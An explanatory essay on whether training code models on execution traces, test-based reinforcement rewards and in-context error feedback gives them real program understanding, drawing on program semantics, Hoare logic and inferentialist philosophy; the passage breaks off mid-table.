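# Does Training on Execution Feedback Give Code Models Grounded Program Understanding?

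## What is execution feedback, and how are code models trained on it?

Execution feedback is any training signal that comes from running code, such as a program's output, an error message, test results, or a step-by-step record of its variables' values. Developers of code-writing language models have long trained them on huge amounts of source code, and in the past few years they have added execution feedback on a large scale. Many of them expect it to do more than improve scores. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, which built Code World Model, argues in *CWM* (2025) that ordinary training treats code like any other text, and that mastering code also requires understanding what it does when it runs. It is still unclear whether execution feedback teaches models this or only makes them more familiar with how programs and their outputs look as text. The answer depends partly on what counts as understanding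 a program.

### Language models in brief

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It works on tokens, the words, word fragments and symbols into which a piece of software cuts the text beforehand. The model in *CWM* has a vocabulary of 128,256 of them. Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026), in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token:

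$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To generate text, the model draws a token from its distribution, appends it, and starts again with the longer text.

Basic training uses next-token prediction, which works the same way on prose and code. The model receives a passage and computes, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next in the passage becomes a little more probable.

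Between input and output, the network computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. Code World Model has 64 layers, and each hidden state contains 6,144 numbers. Hidden states are computed anew for each text, while the model's weights stay the same. So if a model tracks a variable while it processes a program, the variable's current value has to be somewhere in the hidden states, and researchers look for it there with small classifiers called probes.

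### How a program looks and what it does

The following program adds up the whole numbers from n down to 1.

```
s = 0
while n != 0:
    s = s + n
    n = n - 1
```

Its *program state* at any moment of a run consists of the values of all its variables together with the current position in the code. An *execution trace* is the sequence of states that the program passes through on a given input. Starting from n = 3, the run arrives at the loop test four times:

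| Arrival at the test | n | s | Is n != 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | no, the loop ends |

The trace, written as pairs (n, s), is (3,0), (2,3), (1,5), (0,6). A finer trace that logged every executed line would have eleven entries and would include states such as (3,3), which occurs after the first addition and before the first subtraction.

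Of those numbers, only 0 and 1 appear in the program's text. Renaming the variables to `apples` and `total` changes many of the tokens but none of the numbers. Swapping the two lines inside the loop keeps all the tokens, but for n = 3 the program then ends with s = 3 instead of 6. *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) borrows a distinction between two channels in source code. The natural channel includes things like identifiers and comments, while the formal channel, to which traces belong, is what interpreters and compilers use to determine what happens.

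In code that people write, the two channels mostly agree. For example, a variable named `total` usually holds a total. This makes a model's abilities hard to judge, because it could do fairly well using the natural channel alone.

### Ways for a run to reach the weights

Developers bring execution into training in several ways, and these differ a lot in how much about the run ever affects the weights.

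The simplest method is to put results into the training text. Someone runs a program and records the input and output, and the pair becomes one more document for next-token prediction. Liu and colleagues used nearly nine million such examples, each with some starting values, one line of Python, and the values after that line. For the summing program, the document would hold the code, "n = 3" and "s = 6". The model is trained on the final result but not on the steps that produced it. If it predicts 5 where the document has 6, training corrects that one token without showing whether the loop stopped too early or the arithmetic went wrong.

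Training on recorded traces also supervises the intermediate states. The developer logs the state after each line, turns the log into text, and trains the model to produce it. Now (2,3) and (1,5) are prediction targets as well, and training corrects a mistake in either one separately. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes the model as learning a transition function, which predicts the next state from the current state and the statement that executes. During training the model always sees the correct earlier part of the trace, so it needs only (2,3) and the code to predict (1,5) and doesn't have to work through the computation from the start.

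Even the full traces in *CWM* record only local variables, omitting global ones and outside effects such as a changed file, and they abbreviate any value that has stayed the same since the previous step. Some developers also translate traces into prose. For *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a second language model rewrote raw logs as English explanations, about 80 million of them for general Python functions, and the developers discarded those whose final output did not match the real one. That filter checks only the final value, so an error halfway through an explanation could remain.

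Execution traces are written as text, so training on them is still next-token prediction, just on a different kind of document. A sceptic can therefore argue that the model has only learned what traces look like, and nothing in the training procedure alone rules this out.

### Rewards for passing tests

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating a document, something scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring attempts more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the variant in which a fixed checking function does the scoring, instead of a second network trained to predict human preferences. It applied RLVR to mathematics and to following instructions. For code, the natural checker is a test suite. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes running the model's answers to programming-contest problems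 against predefined test cases.

Suppose a model must write a function that sums the numbers from 1 to n, and the tests check that it returns 6 for an input of 3 and 55 for an input of 10. The model writes eight attempts, and three of them pass. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm proposed in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), updates the model by comparing the results of the eight attempts with one another.

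Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the group's mean reward is μ = 3/8 = 0.375. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that mean, is σ = √(3 × 5)/8 ≈ 0.484. Every attempt then gets an *advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The advantage is (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29 for each of the three passing attempts and (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77 for each of the five failures. The optimiser raises the probability of each token in a passing attempt with weight 1.29 and lowers that of each token in a failing attempt with weight 0.77. Practical versions also limit how far a single step can move the model.

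*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the whole update for one problem equals σ times the difference between the average gradient of the passing attempts and that of the failing ones. An attempt's gradient is the change of weights that would make it more probable. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, σ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. On a large set of mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, all eight attempts would fail about two times in three.

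Dividing by σ boosts the advantages on problems where nearly all attempts have the same result, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A single pass among eight attempts gets an advantage of about 2.65, twice that of a pass in the example. Some developers, including Meta's, omit the division, which makes the advantages in the example +0.625 and −0.375. Group sizes also vary. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports experiments with the same set-up as the example, using eight attempts per problem on some 10,000 Python tasks with unit tests, while *DeepSeek-R1* used sixteen attempts and *DeepSeekMath* sixty-four.

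Running the code contributes only one pass or fail per attempt to the weight update, which is at most eight bits for the group. An attempt with the two loop lines swapped returns 3 instead of 6, another has a syntax error, and a third never stops. All three get an advantage of −0.77, so the update doesn't distinguish between these errors. It also doesn't identify the faulty line, because this form of GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. A pointless line in a passing program is reinforced as much as the loop that computes the result, and such accidents tend to cancel out only over many attempts. The pass or fail result can also be wrong, because, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes, some test suites accept incorrect programs.

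So the model isn't trained directly on program states. If this training does teach it to track them, it must do so indirectly, because attempts that use such tracking pass more often and the optimiser strengthens whatever produced the passing attempts.

*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* uses a mixed form, first training the model on explanations and then applying RLVR to output prediction. The reward still amounts to right or wrong, but the model earns it by correctly predicting what a given program outputs rather than by writing a program that works.

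### Feedback in the context

A model can also read the results of running its code. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trains a model this way. The model writes a solution, and the system runs it on a small set of public tests. If any fail, the system adds the failed cases and error messages to the conversation, and the model may try again, up to a total of three attempts. At the end, the model receives a single reward that depends on whether its final solution passes both the public tests and a private set whose results it never sees. Hiding the private tests prevents the model from simply copying expected outputs from the feedback.

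Here the model sees detailed feedback, perhaps that the test expected 6 and the program returned 3, but this information mostly affects the weights only indirectly. The text of such a session mixes tokens that the model wrote with tokens that the environment inserted, and standard practice is to mask the environment's tokens, which means leaving them out of the training objective. The usual reason, given in *What Broke & Why* (2026), is that the model did not choose those tokens, so it makes no sense to reward or punish it for them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds that without the mask, unexpected output from the environment can destabilise training. The error message still influences the update, because the model wrote its next attempt with the message in view. The training therefore strengthens good reactions to the message but does not train the model to predict it.

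*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares two kinds of imitation training for agents that work in a computer terminal, one using only the agents' commands and the other using both the commands and the terminal's responses. After training on commands alone, the model predicted terminal output worse than it had before imitation training, so learning to act in an environment can apparently make a model worse at predicting how that environment responds. The paper conjectures that this loss may partly explain why the same model also gained less from later reinforcement learning.

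A model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so an error message changes its hidden states only for the rest of that conversation.

### From CodeExecutor to 2026

Liu and colleagues trace the idea of teaching neural networks to execute programs to 2014, when Zaremba and Sutskever trained recurrent networks, an architecture that predates today's language models, to read short programs and compute their output. In 2021, a team at Google found that even language models with 137 billion weights generally could not predict what a program would output. Work on "scratchpads" from the same year improved these predictions by having models write out the intermediate steps.

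Liu and colleagues' own system, CodeExecutor, went further and predicted the whole trace, including line order and variable values. They trained it first on the single-line examples, then on variations of programs from the official Python tutorial, and finally on altered versions of contest submissions. On unseen contest programs, it got the output right in 48% of cases and the full trace in 33%. Codex, OpenAI's code model of the time, reached 17% on outputs with a few worked examples in its prompt. The paper also reports that CodeExecutor predicted the value of `alpha` correctly in one complicated test program and wrongly in another, although both contained the same assignment, `alpha = list('abcdefg')`. A Python interpreter would produce the same value both times. In the same year, *TRACED* (2023) used traces to train a model to analyse code without running it.

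Training on test results developed alongside training on execution traces. *CodeMidas* (2026) names CodeRL, from 2022, as an earlier system that combined unit-test feedback with a learned critic, a second network that estimates how good an attempt is. GRPO removed the need for a critic in 2024, and *DeepSeek-R1* showed in January 2025 how effective simple rule-based rewards could be at scale. Code World Model combined both approaches that September, training on traces of more than 120 million Python functions and then using reinforcement learning on tests. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) calls it the first open-weights model to train on Python traces at large scale before the final stages of training. The paper also describes models trained to predict the next state after a debugger command such as a breakpoint. *CodeMidas*, from September 2026, generates tests so that developers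 can turn existing code into training tasks for coding agents.

### The question, stated precisely

Does training on execution feedback give a model an understanding of programs that it would not have got from text alone? To answer this, we need to define both "training on execution feedback" and "understanding of programs".

The baseline for comparison is a model trained on text alone. High accuracy after execution training proves little unless a similar model without that training does worse. Text-only models also see some execution results in training, since tutorials print the output below the example and programmers paste error messages into forums. Maharaj and colleagues write that standard models treat code purely as text and have no inherent understanding of how it executes. This claim about the baseline needs testing as much as the claims for the newer methods do.

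People who seem to disagree about the evidence may be using different standards for "understanding". A behaviour criterion requires the model to be right about what new programs do on new inputs. An invariance criterion requires its answers to stay the same when a program's spelling or layout changes but its meaning does not. A representation criterion, which suits people who care about mechanism, requires the hidden states to encode the program state and the model itself to use that encoding. An inference criterion requires the model to draw and defend the right conclusions about a program, even under rules it has only just encountered. A history criterion requires that the model's states came to carry information about running programs because training selected them for doing so.

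The word "grounding" is similarly ambiguous. Gehring and colleagues use it to mean a model's ability to adjust its code in response to feedback. Philosophers usually use it in a more demanding sense, in which a system's internal states are about something beyond the text without an outside interpreter supplying the meaning. A model could meet the first definition without meeting the second.

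## What must a model grasp if a program's meaning is what it computes?

Computer scientists needed exact definitions of program meaning long before anyone asked whether language models understand code, because proving a compiler correct requires one. The University of Cambridge's *Operational Semantics and Program Equivalence* (2001) sorts these definitions into three broad groups. Denotational semantics assigns each program a mathematical object, operational semantics specifies how a program behaves as it runs, and axiomatic semantics uses a logic for proving properties of programs. The behaviour, invariance and representation criteria come from the denotational and operational accounts, which don't support all three equally well.

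### Programs as functions on states

*Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages* (Scott and Strachey, 1971) explains the denotational approach through the difference between numerals and numbers. The binary numeral 110 is a string of digits that stands for the number six. Four rules determine which number a numeral stands for. The numeral 0 stands for zero, and the numeral 1 stands for one. Putting a 0 at the end of a numeral doubles its value, and putting a 1 there doubles the value and adds one. So 11 stands for 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and 110 stands for 2 × 3 = 6.

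The rules for appending a digit define the value of the longer numeral in terms of the value of the shorter one. Deriving the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts is called compositionality, and it lets four rules cover infinitely many numerals. The rules also determine which numerals mean the same thing. For example, 001101 and 1101 both mean thirteen.

Scott and Strachey treat commands in the same way. A command's meaning is a function from the program state before it runs to the state after. If we write the summing program's state as (n, s), the line `s = s + n` takes (n, s) to (n, s + n), and `n = n - 1` takes (n, s) to (n − 1, s). Running two commands in sequence composes their functions, so the loop's body takes (n, s) to (n − 1, s + n). Swapping the lines gives (n − 1, s + n − 1), which is why the swapped version ends with 3 instead of 6 when n starts at 3.

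A function in this sense is just a correspondence between arguments and values. Two commands have the same meaning if they lead to the same final state from every starting state, however different their code is.

### The meaning of a loop

Loops are harder, because the number of times the body runs depends on the input. Let w be the function that the summing loop denotes. If n is 0, the loop leaves the state alone. Otherwise the body runs once and the loop starts again from the new state, so w has to satisfy

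$$w(n,s)=\begin{cases}(n,s) & \text{if } n=0\\ w(n-1,\;s+n) & \text{if } n\neq 0\end{cases}$$

Since w appears on both sides, this equation doesn't define w until we solve it. A solution is called a fixed point, because putting it into the right-hand side gives the same function back. Lennon-Bertrand (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Denotational Semantics*, shows that such equations can have no solution or many. No ordinary function on the integers satisfies f(x) = f(x) + 1, and every function satisfies f(x) = f(x).

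We can fix this by allowing partial functions, which have no value for some arguments, and choosing the *least* fixed point, the one contained in all the others. We build it by starting with a function w₀ that has no values, substituting it into the right-hand side to get w₁, substituting w₁ to get w₂, and so on. The table shows the final value of s under the first three results. The final n is always 0.

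| | n = −1 | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | no value | s | no value | no value | no value |
| w₂ | no value | s | s + 1 | no value | no value |
| w₃ | no value | s | s + 1 | s + 3 | no value |

Here w₁ covers the runs that end immediately, w₂ adds those in which the body runs once, and w₃ those in which it runs twice. Every run that ends does so after finitely many passes, so some approximation covers it, but as the University of Edinburgh's *Formal Programming Language Semantics note 10* (2002) points out, there is usually no single approximation that covers them all. The loop's meaning is the union of the whole sequence:

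$$w(n,s)=\left(0,\;s+\tfrac{n(n+1)}{2}\right)\ \text{for } n\ge 0,\qquad \text{no value for } n<0$$

The opening line `s = 0` then makes the whole program compute n(n+1)/2. For negative n, the program has no value because the loop never ends. Starting from −1, for example, the variable goes to −2, −3 and so on, never reaching 0. Lennon-Bertrand works through a similar loop for factorials that continues only while its counter is greater than zero, so it stops immediately on a negative number and the program has a value.

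The word "least" matters in this example because the equation has other solutions. Without the restriction, s + n(n+1)/2 satisfies it for all integers, because each pass through the body leaves that value unchanged (a loop invariant). For n = −3 and s = 0 the function gives 3, and it still gives 3 after one pass and after two, but the real program never finishes on that input. A prediction can therefore agree with every step of a run and still be wrong about the run as a whole.

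### Programs as sequences of steps

Operational semantics starts from the steps. Plotkin (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, lecture notes that first appeared in 1981, gives rules for moving between configurations, which pair the code still to run with the current state. This is the rule for a loop whose test b comes out true in state σ:

$$\frac{\langle b,\sigma\rangle\to^{*}\langle \text{true},\sigma\rangle}{\langle \textbf{while } b \textbf{ do } c,\;\sigma\rangle\to\langle c;\ \textbf{while } b \textbf{ do } c,\;\sigma\rangle}$$

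The condition stands above the line and the resulting step below it. If the test is true, a copy of the body c goes in front of the loop. A companion rule ends the loop when the test is false. With W as a name for the summing loop, one pass from the state (3, 0) looks like this:

$$\langle W,(3,0)\rangle\to\langle s{=}s{+}n;\,n{=}n{-}1;\,W,(3,0)\rangle\to\langle n{=}n{-}1;\,W,(3,3)\rangle\to\langle W,(2,3)\rangle$$

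Two more passes lead to (0, 6), where the loop ends. From (−1, 0), the passes lead to (−2, −1), (−3, −3), (−4, −6) and so on without end.

Now compare a program that uses the formula directly:

```
s = n * (n + 1) // 2
n = 0
```

For n = 3, this program goes through (3, 6) to (0, 6), the same final state as the loop's. For n = 1,000, the loop's body makes 2,000 assignments and this program makes two, but both end with s = 500,500. So the two programs compute the same function on n ≥ 0 in very different ways. A person or a model that recognised the loop as a sum could give the right answer without working out the intermediate states.

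The two accounts need not disagree about whether these programs mean the same on n ≥ 0. Plotkin defines two commands as equivalent if, from every starting state, either both end in the same final state or neither ends. The steps in between don't affect equivalence. He also treats the size of a step as a choice. When an abstract machine takes 13 steps to evaluate (1 + (2 + 3)) + (4 + 5), he considers only the four additions to be of real interest.

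Other researchers count the steps as part of the meaning. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) defines a program's meaning as the collection of all its traces. By that definition, the loop and the formula mean different things even for n ≥ 0. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* lists transition systems, traces, relations and functions among the objects that can serve as meanings. The theory permits all of these, so anyone testing a model for understanding has to choose how much detail to require.

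### When one program can replace another

Contextual equivalence links the two accounts. Two pieces of code are contextually equivalent if replacing one with the other in any complete program leaves the observable results the same. The loop and the formula fail this test because a surrounding program can set n to −3, which makes the loop hang while the formula finishes. If the surrounding program always checks that n is at least 0, both give the same results.

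Checking the definition directly would mean going through infinitely many surrounding programs. Denotational semantics avoids this. Lennon-Bertrand proves that in PCF, a small functional language, swapping two pieces of code with the same denotation never changes a program's output. Suppose pieces A and B have the same denotation, and some program containing A outputs 6. The semantics is *sound*, meaning that a program has the same denotation as the value it produces, so this program denotes 6. By compositionality, it still denotes 6 with B in place of A. The semantics is also *adequate*, meaning that a program denoting a number produces that number when it runs, so the version with B also outputs 6.

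In a sound semantics, two expressions with the same denotation are interchangeable. But according to lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, such a semantics might still give different denotations to two expressions that always act the same. Some denotational accounts therefore include distinctions that no run of the program would reveal.

### Tracking less than the full state

Abstract interpretation, a technique from Cousot and Cousot's *Abstract interpretation* (1977), by contrast deliberately ignores detail. A standard example replaces every integer with its sign and then runs the program on signs. It takes some care to write rules for signs that never give a false result. Cousot's *A Formal Introduction to Abstract Interpretation* shows that if zero counts as positive, the rule "positive times negative is negative" makes 0 × −1 negative, although it is 0.

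Suppose the summing loop starts with a negative n and s = 0. After one pass, s is negative and n, now one smaller, is still negative. Both stay negative in every later pass, so n never becomes 0. This proves that the loop runs forever on *every* negative input, which no number of test runs could establish.

Signs are less informative when n starts out positive. After one pass, s is positive and n is either zero or positive. If n is zero, the loop ends with a positive s. If n is positive, the next pass leads to the same two possibilities, so analyzing further passes adds nothing. The analysis shows that s is positive if the loop ends, but it can't show that the loop ends, because the signs alone don't rule out n staying positive forever.

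A model might likewise track some features of the program state and not others, and this affects what researchers should look for inside it. Jin and Rinard study programs that steer a robot around a grid. They probe for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faces an obstacle, but not for the markers it can put down and pick up. A model that tracked only the probed features could predict where the robot ends up, but not how many markers lie there.

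### Right answers and consistent answers

If a program's meaning is the function it computes, a model must get the function's values right to grasp that meaning, and must recognise which inputs have no value because the program never ends. The operational account also supports this behaviour criterion, since soundness and adequacy make the two accounts agree on results.

A lookup table can meet this criterion on any finite set of inputs. For example, a table of the sums for n = 0 to 1,000 is correct on all of those inputs but has no answer for 1,001. It is in effect the approximation w₁₀₀₁, and the loop's meaning is the limit that no such approximation reaches. The criterion therefore covers new programs and new inputs. Finite test suites leave the same gap. The loop, the formula and a loop with the condition `n > 0` all pass the earlier example's tests, where the correct outputs are 6 for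 3 and 55 for 10, but on −3 the first hangs, the second gives 3 and the third gives 0.

Scott and Strachey doubted that right answers show a grasp of meaning. Someone who mistakes numerals for numbers can still do arithmetic, they write, because "the confused mind will give the same answers as the clear-headed person". But such a person has no way to ask whether the digit-by-digit method of addition is *correct*, since answering that requires comparing what the method does to numerals with the sum of the numbers they stand for.

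No language model can judge program equivalence correctly in all cases, and human programmers have no infallible method either. In an example from Lennon-Bertrand, translated here into Python, one function calls `f(x)`, ignores the result and returns `True`, while another just returns `True`. If `f` has no side effects and raises no errors, the two are equivalent exactly when `f` finishes on every input, and no algorithm can decide that for every `f`.

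This limit rules out a method that works for every program, but many individual programs are still easy to settle, as the signs showed for negative n. A fair test therefore measures how wide a range of programs a model handles, and how reliably. Cousot's lecture slides give uncomputability as the reason for using approximations. A sound analysis may leave a question open but never gives a false answer. It seems reasonable to hold models to the same standard and count a confident error as worse than an answer of "unknown".

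The invariance criterion follows from the denotational view that a function's identity doesn't depend on how it is written. Renaming a function's local variables doesn't change what it computes, so a model's answer about the result shouldn't change either. In operational semantics, contextual equivalence supports the same criterion. The criterion applies only to questions about meaning, since renaming can change other properties, such as the number of characters in the program.

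Invariance alone is almost worthless as a criterion, because a model that answers 0 to every question is perfectly invariant. A model that is always right is also invariant. The criterion is useful for models between these extremes because it helps explain their errors. If renaming alone lowers accuracy, the model was relying on the names. How much invariance to demand depends on the account of meaning. If meaning is the computed function, a model should give the same answers when the loop is replaced with the formula for n ≥ 0, but if meaning is the trace, this holds only for questions about the final state.

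### Does a model have to track the steps?

The representation criterion has the weakest support in these theories. Denotational semantics identifies a program with a function from starting to final states and leaves out the intermediate states. Operational semantics describes them, but they are states of the machine that runs the program. Requiring anyone who understands the program to go through matching states internally takes a further assumption.

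Jin and Rinard defend their focus on traces partly by citing studies of people. These link novice programmers' ability to trace code with their ability to explain it. Experts trace code too, in their heads and with debuggers. So tracing is plausibly part of human understanding. But the sum example counts against requiring it, because someone who sees that the loop computes n(n+1)/2 arguably understands the loop better than someone who can only work through a thousand passes.

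A stronger argument is that most loops have no such formula, and the only method that works for every program that ends is to carry out its steps or something equivalent to them. A model that is right about a wide range of unfamiliar programs must therefore be doing some computation of this kind. This doesn't show where or when the model does it. A language model can use its hidden states for all earlier tokens, so it could read a whole program and work out a variable's value only when a question requires it. So if a probe fails to find the value of s at the line that changes it, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't understand the program.

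Some questions about a program concern its intermediate steps. "What is s when n first reaches 1?" has the answer 5 for the loop, but the function from starting to final states doesn't contain that information. That function also can't distinguish a web server that handles requests indefinitely from a loop that does nothing forever, since neither has a final state. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines execution as the final state together with the trace, and tests models on both. Across 11 language models, accuracy on final states reached 90% under the usual rules of the language, but the best accuracy on full traces was 35%. Part of this difference must come from the length of the answer, since even the human-written programs have a median trace of 20 steps. Still, predicting a program's final state and reproducing its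 trace are separate abilities in current models.

The requirement that a model represent program states internally is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about how it gets its answers. The hypothesis is worth testing because a model that computes program states and uses them can be expected to handle programs that differ from its training data, unlike one that relies on something like a lookup table. This is also why the criterion requires the model to use the states as well as encode them. If its hidden states merely preserved a copy of the code and its input, they would contain enough information to determine every later program state, and a sufficiently powerful probe could compute those states even if the model never had.

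## What must a model do if meaning lies in inference?

People who understand the summing program can say what follows from it. If n starts at 3, they know that s ends at 6, that the final s is even, and that anyone who expects 5 is wrong. Inferentialism is the view that the meaning of a sentence consists in connections like these: what would justify it, what follows from it, and what it rules out. Wilfrid Sellars developed the idea, and Robert Brandom turned it into a full theory. Both were concerned with human language, so applying their view to programs extends it.

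### Commitments, entitlements and keeping score

These inferences go beyond formal logic. Brandom (2007), in *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, borrows Sellars's example that if one place lies east of another, the second lies west of the first. This inference is good because of what "east" and "west" mean, regardless of the sentences' logical form. Inferentialists add that the words mean what they do because such inferences are good.

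On this account, making a claim means taking on a commitment that others may ask the speaker to justify. According to *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (Brandom, 2018), a listener who understands a claim knows what the speaker is now committed to, what would entitle the speaker to that commitment, and what is incompatible with it. *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (MacFarlane, 2009) sets out the three relations between claims on which the theory rests. The table illustrates them for the summing program with n starting at 3.

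| Relation | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment-preserving | Commitment to the premise counts as commitment to the conclusion | From "s ends at 6" to "s ends at an even number" |
| Entitlement-preserving | Entitlement to the premise counts as entitlement to the conclusion, unless something defeats it | From "the program passes its tests" to "s ends at 6" |
| Incompatible | Commitment to one claim rules out entitlement to the other | "s ends at 6" and "the program never ends" |

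Brandom pictures conversation as a game in which the players keep score on one another. Suppose Ann tells Ben that s is 6 when the program ends. Ben lists this among her commitments and adds that s is even when the program ends, although she didn't say so. He puts a star beside the claims he thinks she is entitled to make. If Ann has also said that the program never ends, her two statements conflict, so neither gets a star and she has to give one up. Ben can also challenge a claim, and Ann can respond by giving a reason or referring him to someone else who made the claim. Ben's scores depend on his own view of what follows from what, so another listener might score Ann differently.

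MacFarlane objects that these relations are rules for scorekeepers and don't determine what anyone should infer. A person who believes p and sees that q follows may do better to give up p than to accept q. The score also doesn't record how a player arrived at a claim. In MacFarlane's example, Tom says that an apple is ripe and, when challenged, points out that it is a red Winesap. This entitles him to the claim even if he never based it on that fact. A language model could likewise give a correct answer and then a valid justification that played no part in producing the answer. Scorekeeping wouldn't reveal this, which is one reason to examine the model's hidden states as well.

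### How much of meaning is inference?

Brandom distinguishes weak, strong and hyper versions of inferentialism. The weak version holds that a sentence could not mean what it does without at least some of its inferential connections. Brandom considers this uncontroversial, because even people who explain meaning through truth conditions agree that those conditions determine which inferences are good.

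Hyperinferentialism holds that correct inferences between sentences are enough to fix what the sentences mean. Brandom accepts this for logical words but finds it extremely implausible for a word like "red". Part of the meaning of "red" is that people can properly apply it to red things on sight, without inference.

Brandom defends strong inferentialism. On this view, too, inference fixes meaning, but inference includes the link between the circumstances in which someone properly makes a claim and the claim's practical consequences. The circumstances can be perceptions and the consequences can be actions. Brandom imagines a culture in which white is the colour of death and people shun whatever is associated with death. When they use their word for white, these people endorse the step from seeing a white thing to avoiding it.

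On the strong version, program runs help determine what claims about code mean. Seeing a program print 6 entitles someone to say that it prints 6, without any reasoning about the code. The claim also has practical consequences, such as relying on that output in another program. A model that had mastered every inference from one sentence about code to another, but whose claims were never connected to runs, would satisfy the hyper version but not the strong one.

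In *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, Simonelli (2023) argues that the strong version is circular. One of its rules would be that a person who sees a red ball is entitled to say "the ball is red". The rule is meant to help explain what "red" means, but nobody can apply it without already knowing which things are red. He proposes using only inferences between sentences, including some about what other people perceive. For example, one may infer "Ann sees that the ball is red" from "the ball is in front of Ann", "the ball is red" and "the lighting is good". His objection may be weaker for code, because we can describe the relevant circumstance as certain characters appearing on a screen. But calling those characters the *output of a run* still relies on the concept of running a program.

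### Proving what a program does

Proof-theoretic semantics, the formal relative of inferentialism, explains logical words by the rules for using them in proofs. In the logician Gerhard Gentzen's rules for "and", an introduction rule lets us infer "A and B" from A together with B, and elimination rules let us infer A and B individually from "A and B". Brandom's circumstances and consequences generalise these pairs of rules to other words. *Articulating the Structure of Reasons* (Brandom, 2025) presents a more recent formal theory, developed with Ulf Hlobil, in which sentences get their content from their roles as premises and conclusions.

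Hoare logic gives rules of this kind for programs, and it is the classic example of axiomatic semantics. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, published in 1969, works with statements now usually written {P} C {R}. Such a statement means that if P is true before the code C runs, then R is true when C finishes. His rule for loops is

$$\frac{\{P\wedge b\}\;c\;\{P\}}{\{P\}\;\textbf{while } b \textbf{ do } c\;\{P\wedge\neg b\}}$$

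Suppose that whenever P and the loop's test b are both true, running the body c leaves P true. Then P is still true when the loop ends, and b is false. A statement P with this property is an invariant of the loop. For the summing program, with N as the starting value of n, a suitable invariant is

$$s+\frac{n(n+1)}{2}=\frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

The amount already in s plus the amount still to be added always equals the total. For N = 3, the two amounts are 0 and 6, then 3 and 3, then 5 and 1, and finally 6 and 0.

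To prove that the body preserves the invariant, we work backwards through its two lines. Hoare's axiom for assignment states that for something to be true of x after `x = f`, it must be true of f beforehand. So we replace n with n − 1 in the invariant, and then s with s + n. In the table, T is the total N(N+1)/2.

| Point in the loop's body | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| After `n = n - 1` | s + n(n+1)/2 = T |
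| Before `n = n - 1` | s + (n−1)n/2 = T |
| Before `s = s + n` | s + n + (n−1)n/2 = T |

Since n + (n−1)n/2 equals n(n+1)/2, the last row is the invariant again. The opening line `s = 0` makes the invariant true at the start, when n is N. By the loop rule, it is also true at the end, when n is 0, so s = N(N+1)/2.

If we swap the two lines in the body, the same calculation gives s + n(n+1)/2 − 1 = T, which is not the invariant, so the proof fails. The −1 means that each pass lowers s + n(n+1)/2 by 1. Starting from n = 3, three passes lose 3, so the swapped program ends with 3 instead of 6.

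The proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the program, but it establishes the result only if the loop ends. Every step of the proof also works for N = −3, though the loop then never ends. Hoare acknowledges that his rules provide no basis for proving that a program ends. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, had already described how to prove this by finding a quantity that decreases at each step and can't decrease forever. Here, n decreases by one on each pass. If N is at least 0, n can't go below 0, so the loop ends, but if N is negative, n has no lower limit.

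Floyd suggested that standards for proofs about programs could define the meaning of a programming language, independently of any machine that runs it. This comes close to inferentialism about code, since it makes a loop's meaning depend on what one may prove about it. Hoare thought that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be deduced from its text, but he noted that such proofs apply to real runs only if the implementation of the language conforms to the axioms used in the proofs.

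### The inference criterion

If meaning lies in inference, a model that understands a program must draw the right consequences from its claims about it. If the model claims that the summing program computes n(n+1)/2 for every integer, it is committed to the program ending when n starts at −3, and a model that grasps the loop should notice that it doesn't. The model should also be able to defend a correct claim, for example by giving the invariant when asked why the result holds for untested inputs.

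The model must also withdraw a claim when a run contradicts it. If the model predicts 6 for the swapped program and a run returns 3, it is no longer entitled to its prediction unless it finds something wrong with the run, such as a different input or an old version of the file. Withdrawing the prediction also means giving up whatever depended on it, so a model that apologises for the wrong number but still maintains that the final s is even hasn't withdrawn its claim.

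Finally, it must be able to follow newly stated rules. Hoare offers a good example in his treatment of overflow, which occurs when a result is too large for the machine. He describes a tiny arithmetic in which 0, 1, 2 and 3 are the only integers, and three rules for what happens when a sum exceeds 3. Here is what each of them does to the summing program when n starts at 3:

| Rule for results above 3 | Values of s | Final s |
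|---|---|---|
| Start again from 0 | 0, 3, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Stay at 3 | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| The result doesn't exist | 0, 3 | none, the program never completes |

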